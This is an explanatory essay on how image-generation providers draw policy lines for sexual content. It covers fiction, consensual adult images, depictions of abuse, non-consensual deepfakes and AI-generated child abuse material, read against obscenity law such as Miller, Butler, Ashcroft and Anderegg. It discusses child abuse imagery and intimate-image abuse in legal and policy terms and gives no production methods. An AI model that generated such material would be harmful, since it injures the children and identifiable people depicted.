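# Fiction, consensual adult material and depictions of abuse: where image-model policies draw the line

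## What an image model's policy has to decide

An image model is an AI system that makes a picture from a written description (the prompt) or alters a picture the user supplies. The companies that offer these models (providers) set rules on what the models may produce. For sexual images, the rules draw on criminal law, the long practice of rating and cutting films, and each company's view of what business it wants to be in. These rules are hard to write, mostly because a picture leaves out many of the facts needed for a fair decision.

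Suppose a provider receives three requests. A screenwriter wants a still from a drama in which one character sexually assaults another. A second user wants an explicit image of two adults who do not exist. A third wants the same explicit image with a living person's face on one of the bodies. All three results could show two undressed adults in photographic detail. A filter that measured bare skin would score them about the same, but most people would judge them differently. Anyone writing a policy that separates them must answer seven questions.

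| Question | Film scene of an assault | Two invented adults | Same image, living person's face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone look like a child? | No | No | No |
| Is a real person identifiable? | Only if the scene uses a real actor's likeness | No, barring an accidental resemblance | Yes |
| Did that person consent? | Arises only for a real actor | Nobody to ask | Unknown |
| Does the image show abuse? | Yes | No | No |
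| Is it realistic? | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| What is it for? | A film, if the user is truthful | Usually arousal | Arousal, satire, harassment, perhaps a self-portrait |
| Who will see it? | A film crew, later an audience | Perhaps only the user | Perhaps only the user, perhaps the person's colleagues |

### Age, identity, realism and context

The table assumes that everyone in the picture plainly looks adult. If anyone does not, the other rows hardly matter. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM), images that show the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child, is the only kind of media that is illegal to create, possess or distribute in the United States, as Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*. The Supreme Court complicated that rule in 2002 for children who do not exist, and many state legislatures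 have since written laws based on how the person looks. At least thirty states have statutes that expressly reach AI-generated material, according to Olivia D'Andrea's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), an article for the National Association of Attorneys General. Their thresholds differ. Alabama and Arkansas require that the figure be "virtually indistinguishable" from an actual minor, while California requires only that it "appears to be" a person under 18. An invented person has no date of birth, so a provider has to go by how old the person looks (apparent age), whatever the prompt or caption states.

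It can be hard to decide whether an image shows an identifiable person. A non-consensual intimate image is a real or fabricated nude or sexual image of an identifiable person, made or shared without that person's consent. In *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, imagine an investigator who finds an AI-generated intimate image and cannot tell whether its subject is fictional. If the subject is fictional, the image falls outside the category. Existing guidance does not specify how close a resemblance has to be, or which features count.

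A face swap always uses a real person's likeness. It is less clear whether a wholly generated face does. Mai and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Hatef Otroshi Shahreza and Sébastien Marcel, who used a numerical similarity threshold and could match synthetic faces to real faces in the training data in every dataset they tried. But when people looked at the matches, some contained no visible face, and reviewers disagreed about whether the faces in others were alike.

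A list of famous faces would not solve the problem either. In research on one online forum, cited in the same paper, non-celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets of AI "nudification" (using software to undress someone in a photograph), compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. A provider might recognise a film star, but its only clue that a request targets the user's neighbour is that the user has uploaded a photograph of someone.

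Lawmakers also disagree slightly about what "realistic" means. In ordinary use, an image is realistic if a reasonable viewer would think the people in it were real. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the bloc's AI Act, ties realism to the credible portrayal of a person's face, voice or body, "regardless of the realism of the context". The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers fabricated images that a reasonable person, viewing them "as a whole", could not distinguish from authentic ones. Neither definition covers a crude cartoon, but a convincing likeness of a real person in an obviously impossible setting fits the European definition and may not fit the American one.

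The remaining considerations are purpose and audience. They are part of an image's context, meaning the facts outside the picture that affect its meaning, such as the surrounding work and accompanying text. Courts need context to identify obscenity, sexual material that falls outside free-speech protection because it fails a legal test of offensiveness and worth. A provider has much less context to work with. Anyone can claim to be a screenwriter in a prompt, and once the user has saved the file, the provider has little idea where it goes. Yet where it goes can determine whether a crime has taken place. According to Mai and colleagues, American federal law punishes people who distribute non-consensual intimate images of adults but not people who only make or keep them, whereas England and Wales also punish making them.

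### Fiction, consensual adult material and depictions of abuse

Three labels turn up constantly in debates over these rules, and people often use them as if every image belonged under exactly one.

Fiction is work with invented characters and events, even when real actors perform it. Consensual adult material is sexual material made with adults who agreed to take part or, if no real person took part, sexual material that presents invented adults as willing. A depiction of abuse is an image that shows a sexual act as forced or exploitative, whether the abuse was real or staged.

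The labels "fiction", "consensual adult material" and "depiction of abuse" overlap because the first describes where the events come from, the second who agreed, and the third what the viewer sees. If two adult actors rehearsed an assault scene and consented throughout, the scene is still both fiction and a depiction of abuse. A picture of consensual sex between two invented adults is both fiction and consensual adult material.

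The picture with the living person's face doesn't fit any of the labels well. It shows no abuse, and the two figures may be smiling, but making or sharing it can itself be abuse, and much of the literature and the law now classify it that way. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treat non-consensual intimate imagery as one form of image-based sexual abuse, a term that scholars adopted to replace "revenge porn". The European Union goes further in the preamble to its regulation, describing such material as sexual violence and abuse against individuals, particularly women.

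A provider that asked only whether an image shows abuse would refuse the screenwriter and serve the user who borrowed someone's face. By most people's standards, both decisions would be wrong. Asking only whether the image is fiction would work little better, because that user can truthfully say that nothing in the picture ever happened. Fiction is also no defence to the most serious charge, since some legal definitions of CSAM cover fully synthetic images, which are computer-made and show no real, identifiable person.

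Meta's *Adult Sexual Exploitation* policy, which governs what people may post on its platforms, shows one way to handle the overlap. It bans imagery of non-consensual sexual touching but makes a qualified exception for real-world art that depicts people who are not real. Because the exception depends on where an image came from, a moderator has to determine both the image's origin and what it shows before applying the ban or the exception.

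### Whose consent?

"Consensual" is the word that does most of the work in these policies, and it changes meaning from one request to the next.

A film performer consents to what they will do on set, what the camera will record, and what the producers may release. The character's consent is separate and part of the plot. An actor can agree to play a victim, and viewers cannot see that agreement in the finished scene but infer it from knowing that they are watching a film. Agreement to one stage also does not carry over to the next. Under the U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act, a person's consent to the creation of an intimate image does not establish consent to its publication. The Act also excludes what someone voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting, which on a plain reading protects the distributor of a scene that an actor performed for release. It would not obviously protect someone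 who fabricated a new scene of that actor, because the actor never exposed what the new picture shows.

When a user generates a sexualised image of a real person, no act took place, so the person can consent only to the image itself. The amended AI Act requires consent to that particular generation or manipulation to be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", as quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* by Jarovsky (2026), who writes on AI law. Because consent must be specific, a person who agreed to one synthetic nude has not agreed to the next. Some companies ask for proof of consent. Luma AI's *Content Policy*, for example, bars sexualised depictions of any real person without "explicit, freely given, and documented consent".

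There is a serious argument that the older law on intimate images does not cover fabricated ones. American courts have mostly upheld state bans on sharing real intimate photographs because disclosure without consent concretely harms an individual. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) raises two difficulties with extending that reasoning to a fabricated picture. The picture does not assert that the person did what it shows, and nobody took private material from that person to make it. These objections are stronger against a justification based on privacy alone than against one based on dignity and control over one's own sexual image, which are among the grounds the European Union gives. The distinction between real and fabricated pictures may also matter little to a victim whose classmates have all seen the picture.

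An invented person cannot give or refuse permission, so "consensual" can only mean that the figures in the picture appear willing. Providers who write "we allow only consensual adult content" tend to confuse this with a real person's permission to be depicted. Lack of permission is reason enough to refuse to use a living person's face, but it is no reason to refuse an invented assault scene, because there was nobody to ask. A provider that wants to refuse that scene needs another reason, such as that viewers could mistake it for a recording of a real crime, that the user wants it for arousal rather than for a film, or that the company would rather not make such images. Neither sense of consent can make sexual material involving a child acceptable, whatever the story or caption says.

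### Where a provider can act

A provider can intervene at several points between collecting training data and receiving a complaint, and it knows different facts at each point.

A policy can begin with the images used to train the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document for its image generator, mentions safety classifiers, programs that label a prompt or an image as allowed or disallowed under a policy. They help prevent or reduce the use of explicit material in training, including sexual content involving minors. Removing known abuse images is necessary but not enough, because a model can combine things it learned separately, as *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) explains. Filtering training data is also imprecise. Removing all nudity makes explicit requests harder to fulfil, but it also makes the model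 worse at figure drawing, and the company still can't tell whether a request depicts a fictional couple or uses a real person's face.

The prompt contains names, stated ages and the user's account of the purpose. OpenAI has a language model check each request before the image model receives it, and a separate monitor then examines the text together with any picture the user uploaded. The same monitor checks the finished image before the user sees it. No one can judge apparent age or realism until the image is finished, because the model may not draw what the prompt describes.

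OpenAI's own test gives some idea of how the work is divided between these stages. Its staff wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden images and counted the outcomes. Across all categories, one of the two new models returned a harmless picture 77.0% of the time, and the safeguards blocked another 21.9%. For sexual content, the model returned a harmless picture only 10.4% of the time, the safeguards blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% were forbidden images that would have reached the user. OpenAI therefore relies almost entirely on blocking for sexual requests. The test doesn't measure how often the safeguards also block the screenwriter, because every prompt was meant to produce something forbidden.

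A single request for a nude with a particular face is ambiguous, but an account's history can remove the doubt, for example if it contains forty such requests, each with a different classmate's face. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) allows the company to suspend or end a violator's access.

Finally, a policy has to decide how to handle reports from outside the company. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) describes a removal process for people who appear in intimate images on Grok, the company's AI system. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires covered platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Providers also send reports of their own. D'Andrea puts the number of AI-related reports to the CyberTipline, the American clearing house for online child exploitation, at roughly 4,700 in 2023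 and 400,000 in 2025, of which the centre that runs it judged more than 182,000 actionable.

Unfortunately, the person depicted, who knows for certain whether she consented, usually becomes involved only at the last stage, after someone has made the picture and often after others have seen it. The European Union tries to establish consent earlier for systems built to make intimate images, by saying that their providers should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent.

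All of this also assumes that the provider runs the model on its own machines. Some companies publish their models for anyone to download, and then they cannot monitor prompts or block images. They can control only what the model is trained on and the terms of its licence. Stability AI's policy also covers people who host its models themselves, but a company can respond to a breach only after learning of it.

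### What the law forbids and what a company declines to make

The law sets a minimum that varies by country. The European Union raised its minimum on 2 December 2026, when a ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate material or CSAM took effect (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). A provider breaks the ban by offering a system intended to produce such material, or by offering one without reasonable and adequate safeguards when such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Except for smaller firms, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

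This ban covers only one of the three requests, the one for a living person's face, and only when that person has not consented. The regulation's preamble expressly excludes nude material that depicts no identifiable person. Other laws may still apply to the assault scene or the invented couple, depending on the country and how explicit the picture is.

A company may refuse far more than that. Constitutional guarantees of free speech restrain governments, so a private firm that declines to draw something isn't censoring anyone in the legal sense. Stability AI prohibits content relating to sexual intercourse, sexual acts or sexual violence, which rules out all three requests without the company having to identify anyone depicted. A provider that permits explicit pictures of invented adults has to tell invented faces from real ones every time, with large fines for systematic failure and no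 agreed test of resemblance. Refusing everything explicit avoids that problem, but it also means refusing the screenwriter and adults who wanted a picture of an invented person.

Critics tend to call any such refusal over-refusal, but the term is more useful if it covers only requests that the provider's own policy allows. When Stability AI refuses the request for the invented couple, it is applying its rule as written, so anyone who objects is disagreeing with the rule. When a provider whose policy permits artistic nudes blocks a life-drawing study, the rule may be sound, but the classifier has mislabeled the picture.

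## Miller v. California and R. v. Butler: two tests of obscenity

When a sexual picture shows no child and no identifiable person, the main criminal limit on it in the United States and Canada is obscenity law. The US Supreme Court's 1973 test depends on whether the material is offensive and worthless, while the Supreme Court of Canada's 1992 test depends on whether it is likely to cause harm. Both countries had earlier inherited a rule from the 1868 English case *R. v. Hicklin*, which treated a publication as obscene if it tended to "deprave and corrupt" readers open to immoral influence. Under that rule, a court could ban a novel because of its likely effect on the most impressionable person who might read it.

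### The three parts of the American test

In *Roth v. United States* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech, does not protect obscenity. For the next sixteen years, the justices could not agree on how to recognise it. In 1966 three of them said that prosecutors had to prove a work "utterly without redeeming social value", which meant proving a negative. From 1967 the Court reversed a conviction whenever at least five justices, each using a different test, thought the material protected, and it disposed of 31 cases this way.

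The U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973) finally produced a majority, by five votes to four. Miller had mailed five unsolicited brochures to a restaurant in Newport Beach, California, where the manager opened the envelope in front of his mother. The brochures advertised four books and a film, mostly through explicit pictures and drawings. Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion set out three findings that a jury must make before it can convict:

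1. To an average person applying the community's current standards, the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex.
2. The work shows or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and state law specifically defines that conduct.
3. The work as a whole has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

California's statute defined a prurient interest as a "shameful or morbid interest in nudity, sex, or excretion". Under that definition, a picture isn't prurient just because it arouses people, but jurors have to decide for themselves when a healthy interest becomes morbid.

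The Court gave examples of what a state could list as patently offensive: sexual acts "actual or simulated", masturbation, excretory functions and lewd exhibition of the genitals. It did not include plain nudity. Because the examples include simulated acts, an invented image can be obscene even if nobody performed the act it shows.

Jurors decide both prurience and offensiveness as questions of fact, using their own knowledge of their community's standards. In Miller's trial, the community was the state of California. The Court saw no reason why people in Maine or Mississippi should have to accept what Las Vegas tolerates. The "average person" standard is meant to keep jurors from judging a work by its effect on someone unusually sensitive or impossible to shock.

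Serious value, by contrast, does not depend on whether most people approve of a work's ideas. In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the Court held that jurors must ask whether a reasonable person would find such value in the work, and that local opinion does not decide the answer. Appeal judges can also review the constitutional questions independently.

Miller's requirement that a work be "taken as a whole" prevents a prosecutor from convicting a novelist over one page. It also prevents a pornographer from avoiding conviction by adding one page of serious material. The Court repeated an earlier remark that a quotation from Voltaire on the flyleaf does not redeem an obscene book. The Court applied the phrase to prurience and value but not to offensiveness, so a lawful book can contain a patently offensive page.

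### One drawing, judged twice

Take an explicit drawing of two adults having sex. Someone sells it as a single print, with no title and no text.

The whole work is then one drawing. The act is on the Court's list of examples, and jurors deciding whether the drawing appeals to prurient interest have little besides the sex to consider. Any serious value has to come from the drawing itself, perhaps from its skill, and an art historian might testify to that for the defence. A conviction is possible but far from certain, since explicitness alone does not make material obscene, and jurors in two counties could reasonably disagree about this drawing.

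If the same drawing appeared on page 140 of a serious graphic novel about a marriage after one partner's illness, a juror could still find it patently offensive. But the jury would have to consider the prurient appeal and value of the entire book. If a reasonable reader would find serious literary value in it, the prosecution fails, because the state must prove all three elements. Adding one page of dialogue to two hundred pages of explicit drawings would not protect a publisher, just as a Voltaire quotation on the flyleaf would not redeem an otherwise obscene book.

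The outcome changes although nothing in the drawing does. Someone who saw only page 140 would be missing the evidence that matters most.

### Vague words and local juries

William Brennan, who had written the *Roth* opinion, dissented in *Miller*. By then he had concluded that no wording could adequately separate obscenity from protected expression, and that nobody could be sure material was obscene until five justices "applying inevitably obscure standards" had ruled that it was. William Douglas also dissented, objecting that California could now imprison a man under standards that did not exist when he mailed his brochures.

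The majority replied that criminal law has never required perfect precision, and that hard marginal cases don't make a statute void. Dealers would have fair notice, because they could be prosecuted only for material depicting "hard core" conduct that a state had spelled out in advance. This reply works well for the list of sexual acts, which a dealer can read before printing anything, but less well for prurience and offensiveness, because the dealer learns only at trial how a local jury judges them.

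Brennan and Arthur Goldberg had objected to local standards in 1964, arguing that sellers would stop supplying strict places rather than risk prosecution there. Burger answered that a national standard would suppress at least as much, because it would remove material from places where people accept it. He added that juries reach different results under every criminal statute. The Miller brochures had already led to one prosecution, which a Los Angeles judge dismissed before trial, at least partly because prosecutors had not produced evidence required by state law.

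Burger's argument made sense for sellers who chose which towns to mail their material to, but it makes less sense for a website that reaches every town at once. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*, accepts that community standards are hard to determine in the internet age and that it is unclear what would now count as obscene.

### Harm in place of offence

Donald Butler opened a shop in Winnipeg in August 1987 that sold and rented hard-core videotapes. He faced 250 obscenity counts. The trial judge convicted him on eight of them, and the provincial appeal court convicted him on the rest. In *R. v. Butler and McCord* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the obscenity law but reinterpreted it and ordered a new trial. John Sopinka wrote for seven of the nine judges.

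Canada's Criminal Code treats a publication as obscene if a dominant characteristic is the "undue exploitation of sex", alone or combined with crime, horror, cruelty or violence. Justice Sopinka had to define "undue". Earlier judges had used a national standard of tolerance, based on what Canadians would not tolerate *other* Canadians being exposed to, whatever their own tastes. Sopinka tied tolerance to the risk of harm, by which he meant predisposing people to antisocial conduct, such as men's physical or mental mistreatment of women. Disgust was no longer enough, because under the Charter, Canada's constitutional bill of rights, Parliament could not criminalize something merely to enforce conventional sexual morality.

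He then divided explicit material into three classes.

| Explicit material | Usual result under *Butler* |
|---|---|
| Sex with violence or threats of violence | Almost always undue |
| Sex without violence that degrades or dehumanises people | Undue if the risk of harm is substantial |
| Sex with neither | Generally tolerated, unless the makers used children |

The drawing of the couple falls into the last class, so it would ordinarily be lawful in Canada even as a single print. Under *Miller*, it was safe only as part of the graphic novel. A drawing of a sexual assault would fall into the violent class and would need a defence.

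Judges call that artistic defence the "internal necessities" test. They apply it last, and only if the sexual material would be undue on its own. The court looks at the whole work to see whether the scene has a justifiable role in the plot or theme or is the work's main object. Relevant evidence includes the artist's purpose, the development of story and character, and camera technique. Film classification boards use context in a similar way. The court resolves any doubt in the artist's favour. The idea dates from 1962, when the Court cleared *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

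### When the people in the scene seem willing

*Butler*'s most unusual feature is its treatment of apparent consent. Sopinka described degrading material as placing women, and sometimes men, in positions of "subordination, servile submission or humiliation". He wrote that consent cannot make such a scene acceptable and that the appearance of consent sometimes makes it worse. *Obscenity and Pornography* (2001), a York University course chapter, reprints the passage.

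In Butler, Justice Sopinka located the harm in the effect on viewers, who may come to regard humiliation as normal. A scene in which a woman seems to welcome humiliation may have that effect more strongly than one in which she resists, and her actual experience on set has little bearing on it. A provider that permits any scene in which the invented figures look happy is therefore relying on apparent consent, which the Canadian judges expressly refused to treat as decisive.

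Some adults enjoy playing at submission, and a judge who doesn't share the taste may see their game as degrading. Sopinka acknowledged that opinions differ on what counts as degrading, and he hoped to keep judges' own tastes out of the matter by making the community the arbiter.

Neither court made a real person's permission part of its test. A fabricated picture of a living woman having ordinary, affectionate sex would probably be tolerated under Butler, and an American jury could find it inoffensive under Miller. She would be objecting to the use of her likeness, which obscenity law was not designed to address.

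### How good is the evidence of harm?

Sopinka conceded that the social science was in dispute and that a direct link between obscenity and harm might be impossible to establish, but he thought it reasonable to presume that exposure to images changes attitudes and beliefs. In his view, Parliament needed only a "reasoned apprehension of harm". He relied on earlier cases in which the Court had upheld limits on advertising to young children and on hate propaganda without conclusive proof.

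Critics found this reasoning weak. In the *Ottawa Law Review* in the 1990s, David Crerar accused Sopinka of sleight of hand in linking harm, community tolerance and categories of pornography, and called the result "more palliative than principled". The standard of tolerance had the same weakness. Richard Moon pointed out in the same journal that a judge needed no evidence of public attitudes and could rely on personal knowledge of them. A court could therefore send a shopkeeper to prison after presuming the harm and making its own estimate of the public's tolerance of it.

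*Butler* can be defended on the grounds that legislators often have to act before researchers agree, and that the law was limited in scope. Robertson (1992), in *Obscenity*, a briefing for the Canadian Parliament, lists the limits that persuaded the Court: the law did not forbid erotica that was neither violent nor degrading, it spared work with artistic, literary or scientific merit, and it did not extend to private use. These limits make a decent case for having some law of this kind. They are less help to a judge deciding whether a particular videotape carries a substantial risk, because nobody has evidence about that videotape.

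The Court later moved partway towards its critics. In *R. v. Labaye* (2005), as *Reconstitutions of Harm* recounts, it replaced the community standard of tolerance with "objectively ascertainable harm". *Butler* is still worth studying for its three classes and its reasoning about consent.

### The bookshop and the border

Little Sisters Book and Art Emporium opened in Vancouver in 1983 and sold mainly gay and lesbian books, most of them imported from the United States. Customs officers applied the Criminal Code's definition of obscenity at the border. Between 20,000 and 40,000 items a day passed through Vancouver's mail centre, and officers examined at most about a tenth of them.

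The trial judge in *Little Sisters Book & Art Emporium v. Canada* found that other bookshops carried many titles that customs had prohibited when Little Sisters tried to import them. The Vancouver Public Library routinely displayed some of the titles the shop stocked. Some requests for review took more than a year. When the case reached the Supreme Court of Canada in 2000, Ian Binnie wrote for the majority that there was no evidence that homosexual erotica was proportionately more likely to be obscene than heterosexual erotica. The majority held that customs had violated the owners' right to equality.

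Binnie nevertheless upheld the definition of obscenity. He reasoned that officials had applied a neutral law in a discriminatory way, so the remedy was better administration. Frank Iacobucci disagreed and thought the customs scheme itself would inevitably violate free expression. Outside the Court, *The Little Sisters Case* called it implausible that the law had nothing to do with customs' failures. Xtra's *Little Sister's still needs a babysitter* objected that nothing in the ruling forced officers to change and that small shops could not afford to appeal every seizure. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Little Sisters Refused Advance Costs to Battle Canada Customs* (2007) records the shop's second appearance before the Supreme Court.

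The statute draws no distinction by sexual orientation, as Binnie says, but "degrading" requires an official to interpret what a sexual act means to the people in it, and officials are likely to misread unfamiliar acts. Taylor, in *Gay and Lesbian Pornography and the Obscenity Laws in Canada*, concluded that the *Butler* test was itself inadequate for this material. A provider whose policy bans "degrading" images faces the same problem, since its reviewers and safety classifiers also have to make quick decisions in bulk. It would be wise to compare their refusal rates for gay and straight material.

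### Age checks and material obscene only for minors

Since *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), American states have also been able to keep some sexual material from minors even though adults have a right to see it. The test applies each part of *Miller* to minors, so the material must be prurient, patently offensive and without serious value for them.

In 2023 Texas passed a law requiring commercial websites to verify that every visitor is at least 18 if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The sites must use government identification or transaction data. Representatives of the pornography industry sued, arguing that the law burdens adults, who have a right to view the material.

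The result depended on how closely judges should examine such a law. Under strict scrutiny, a state must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it, and most laws fail. Under intermediate scrutiny, the interest need only be important, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), six U.S. Supreme Court justices chose intermediate scrutiny and upheld the age checks. Clarence Thomas wrote that the burden on adults is incidental because they may see this material but have no right to avoid proving their age first, which shops already require in person.

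Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), agreed that children have no right to this material and that states have a compelling interest in shielding them from it. She objected that the Texas law makes it harder for adults to see speech that the Constitution protects for them, and does so because of what the speech contains, which ordinarily triggers strict scrutiny. The Court had applied strict scrutiny to two federal internet laws in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) and *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004). Thomas classed those laws as bans, with age checks available only as a defence to prosecution. Kagan thought the Texas law might well survive strict scrutiny, according to her dissent as quoted in Ballotpedia's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*, but she wanted Texas to show that it had limited no more adult speech than necessary.

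Eidelman (2025), who was one of the industry's lawyers in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, notes that the age check exposes an adult visitor's identity and can create a record of the sexual content they view. But according to both Eidelman and the *Harvard Law Review* comment, the ruling is likely to have a narrow reach, because only sexual material can be lawful for adults and unprotected for children.

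*Paxton* concerns the age of the viewer, not how old the people in a picture look. An age check also does not make an obscene picture lawful. In *Butler*, Sopinka had rejected restrictions on access as a substitute for prohibition, because material that harms women does the same harm when it is harder to buy.

It is also unclear how the Texas threshold of more than a third would apply to an image model. The share is easy to calculate for a site with a fixed library of films, but a general image generator has no such library, and explicit pictures may be a small part of what its users make. A service that advertised explicit pictures and produced little else would be much more likely to meet the threshold.

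### A picture without a surrounding work

Both tests grew out of cases about existing material, such as brochures and videotapes, which a court could examine in full. An image model creates a picture on request, and the film that would justify the screenwriter's assault scene may be half written or may never exist.

A provider applying either test has to decide what counts as the work as a whole. If it is the single image, every picture is treated like the untitled print, and an assault scene falls into Canada's violent class with no story to support a defence. If it is the user's whole project, the provider has to take the user's word for what the project is. An intermediate option is to count the conversation and the other images from the same session. This gives a reviewer some evidence, since forty consecutive panels with dialogue are harder to fake than a one-line claim to be a novelist.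 But it favours people who draft inside the tool over those who keep their scripts elsewhere.

Charles Gonthier, who wrote separately in *Butler*, raised a similar problem. He thought that a depiction of ordinary intercourse would cause little concern in a book but might be obscene on a billboard, where it appears without "any context whatsoever". A generated picture also appears without context, but nobody has to look at it except the person who requested it.

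That difference matters a good deal in both countries. Miller had sent unsolicited brochures, and the majority stressed the state's interest in protecting unwilling recipients and children. The U.S. Supreme Court had already protected the possession of obscene material at home in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), and *Butler* addressed only public distribution and exhibition. Neither court had to decide whether a company distributes a picture by making it for one customer who keeps it.

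A generated picture also has no obvious community whose standards apply. A user in Mississippi may send a request to a company in California, whose servers are in a third state, and never show the picture to anyone. *Miller* lets jurors apply their local standards, but a provider has to decide before anyone knows whether or where there will be a trial. If it follows the standards of the strictest place it serves, it withholds pictures that people elsewhere would accept, which was Burger's objection to a national standard. If it varies the rule by location, it has to guess how local juries would judge pictures they will usually never see.

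## Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition and United States v. Anderegg: computer-made child abuse images

American courts judge sexual photographs of real children under a separate body of law from obscenity, based on harm to the child photographed. Appearing in a serious graphic novel therefore does not protect such a photograph, though it can protect an explicit drawing of two adults from an obscenity conviction. Image models make the law on child photographs harder to apply because they can produce images that look like photographs of children who do not exist.

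On 25 August 2026, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) that the government could not prosecute a Wisconsin man for keeping obscene computer-made child abuse images at home. The three judges expressed misgivings about the result but followed four binding Supreme Court decisions made between 1969 and 2002.

### From the home to the child

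In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), as the Seventh Circuit recounts, police found three reels of obscene film in a man's home, and Georgia convicted him of possessing them. Georgia argued that it had a right to protect his mind from the effects of obscenity. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction, holding that a state may not tell a man what he can read or watch alone in his own house. The films were still obscene, and Georgia could have prosecuted whoever sold them to him. The Court added in a footnote that a government might have compelling reasons to override this right for other kinds of material.

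The defendant in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) had sold an undercover officer two films showing the sexual exploitation of young boys. New York's highest court struck down the state law he had broken, partly because it was not limited to obscenity and could have applied to medical books. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, mainly because of the harm to children. It reasoned that a film of abuse is a permanent record, so each new copy adds to the harm, and that selling it gives someone a financial reason to abuse more children. The Court also thought such material had next to no value.

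Under *Ferber*, CSAM has no free-speech protection, whether or not it is obscene. Prosecutors therefore do not have to satisfy the *Miller* obscenity test, which covers offensiveness and serious value.

The Court addressed possession at home in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990). Police had found four sexually explicit photographs of adolescents in the defendant's house, and he relied on *Stanley v. Georgia*. The Court said the difference was obvious. Georgia had tried to protect the viewer's mind, while Ohio was trying to protect children by destroying the market for the pictures, and it could reasonably pursue buyers as well as sellers. The Court also cited evidence that abusers show such pictures to other children to seduce them.

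The market argument is weaker against someone who downloads an old abuse photograph without paying. Cavedon (2026), in *Carnal Knowledge*, thinks the Court's focus on harm and economics misses the central issue, and would base the ban on children's rights and privacy instead. That basis better explains why looking at the photograph wrongs the child in it, even decades later. It doesn't help justify banning an image that depicts no real child, because the image violates no one's privacy.

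### A child who does not exist

The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 extended the federal ban to any picture, including a computer-generated one, that "is, or appears to be" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. The Free Speech Coalition, the adult-industry trade association that later challenged the Texas age checks, sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck the provision down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002).

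The 1996 Act did not follow *Miller*. It could ban a picture that was not patently offensive and had serious value, so the government could not defend it as an obscenity law and relied on *Ferber* instead. The Court replied that *Ferber* had depended on how the material was made. If no child took part, there is no record of abuse to circulate and no abuse for sales to fund. *Osborne* did not help the government either, because Ohio had been protecting the children in the photographs. The Court also rejected the government's four other justifications, and prosecutors used very similar ones in *Anderegg* more than twenty years later.

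The 2002 decision concerned fully synthetic images, which courts call "virtual" CSAM. Morphed images, which are ordinary pictures of real children altered to show them in sexual scenes, came under a separate clause of the 1996 Act. The trade association did not challenge that clause, so the Court did not rule on it, but it remarked that morphed images affect real children and are in that sense closer to the material in *Ferber*.

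This remark settled nothing, but the reasoning behind it is clear. Nobody abused the child to make the picture, so one of *Ferber*'s grounds is missing, but circulating it still harms her because her classmates can recognise her. Cavedon's privacy argument would apply too. A provider whose model edits uploaded photographs may receive a picture of a real child at any time, and would be reckless to treat the 2002 decision as permission to sexualise that child.

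### Congress adds obscenity

Congress tried again in 2003 with the PROTECT Act. One of its provisions, section 1466A of Title 18 of the federal code, covers an obscene visual depiction "of any kind" that shows a minor in sexually explicit conduct. It expressly includes computer-generated pictures and applies even if the minor does not exist. Prosecutors using it have to prove obscenity, but they don't have to prove that a real child was involved, which image models have made much harder to determine.

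The Act also banned computer images "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor, whether or not they were obscene. Reason's *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography* reports that one scholar considers this provision clearly unconstitutional. It looks hard to reconcile with the 2002 decision, in which the Court had already considered how closely synthetic pictures might resemble real ones. State laws that depend only on whether a figure "appears to be" under 18 are open to the same objection.

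The California bill that Reason discussed required the pictures to be obscene, which addressed the 2002 decision in *Ashcroft*. But it also banned possession, which conflicted with the 1969 decision in *Stanley*. An obscenity requirement is therefore not enough to let legislators ban these pictures completely.

Federal prosecutors now bring obscenity charges mainly alongside child pornography charges. Kinsley (2026), in *The Myth Revisited*, examined prosecutions from 2015 to 2025 and found that federal cases against producers of adult material had nearly disappeared. Prosecutors now use the *Miller* test, which the Supreme Court developed in a case about unsolicited advertisements for sexually explicit books and a film, to reach pictures of children who may not be real.

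### The charges against Steven Anderegg

In October 2023 Meta reported an Instagram user to the CyberTipline after the user sent a minor's account a direct message containing what looked like AI-generated abuse images. Investigators linked the sender's account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer with a background in AI, and searched his home and devices. The government alleges that he used Stable Diffusion, an image model he had installed on his laptop, to make hundreds of photorealistic sexual images of young children.

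"CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM," Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said in the Justice Department's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*. The department wanted to treat the material that way, but AI-generated images and images of real abuse are different in constitutional law, and the prosecutors had to rely on the obscenity provision in section 1466A.

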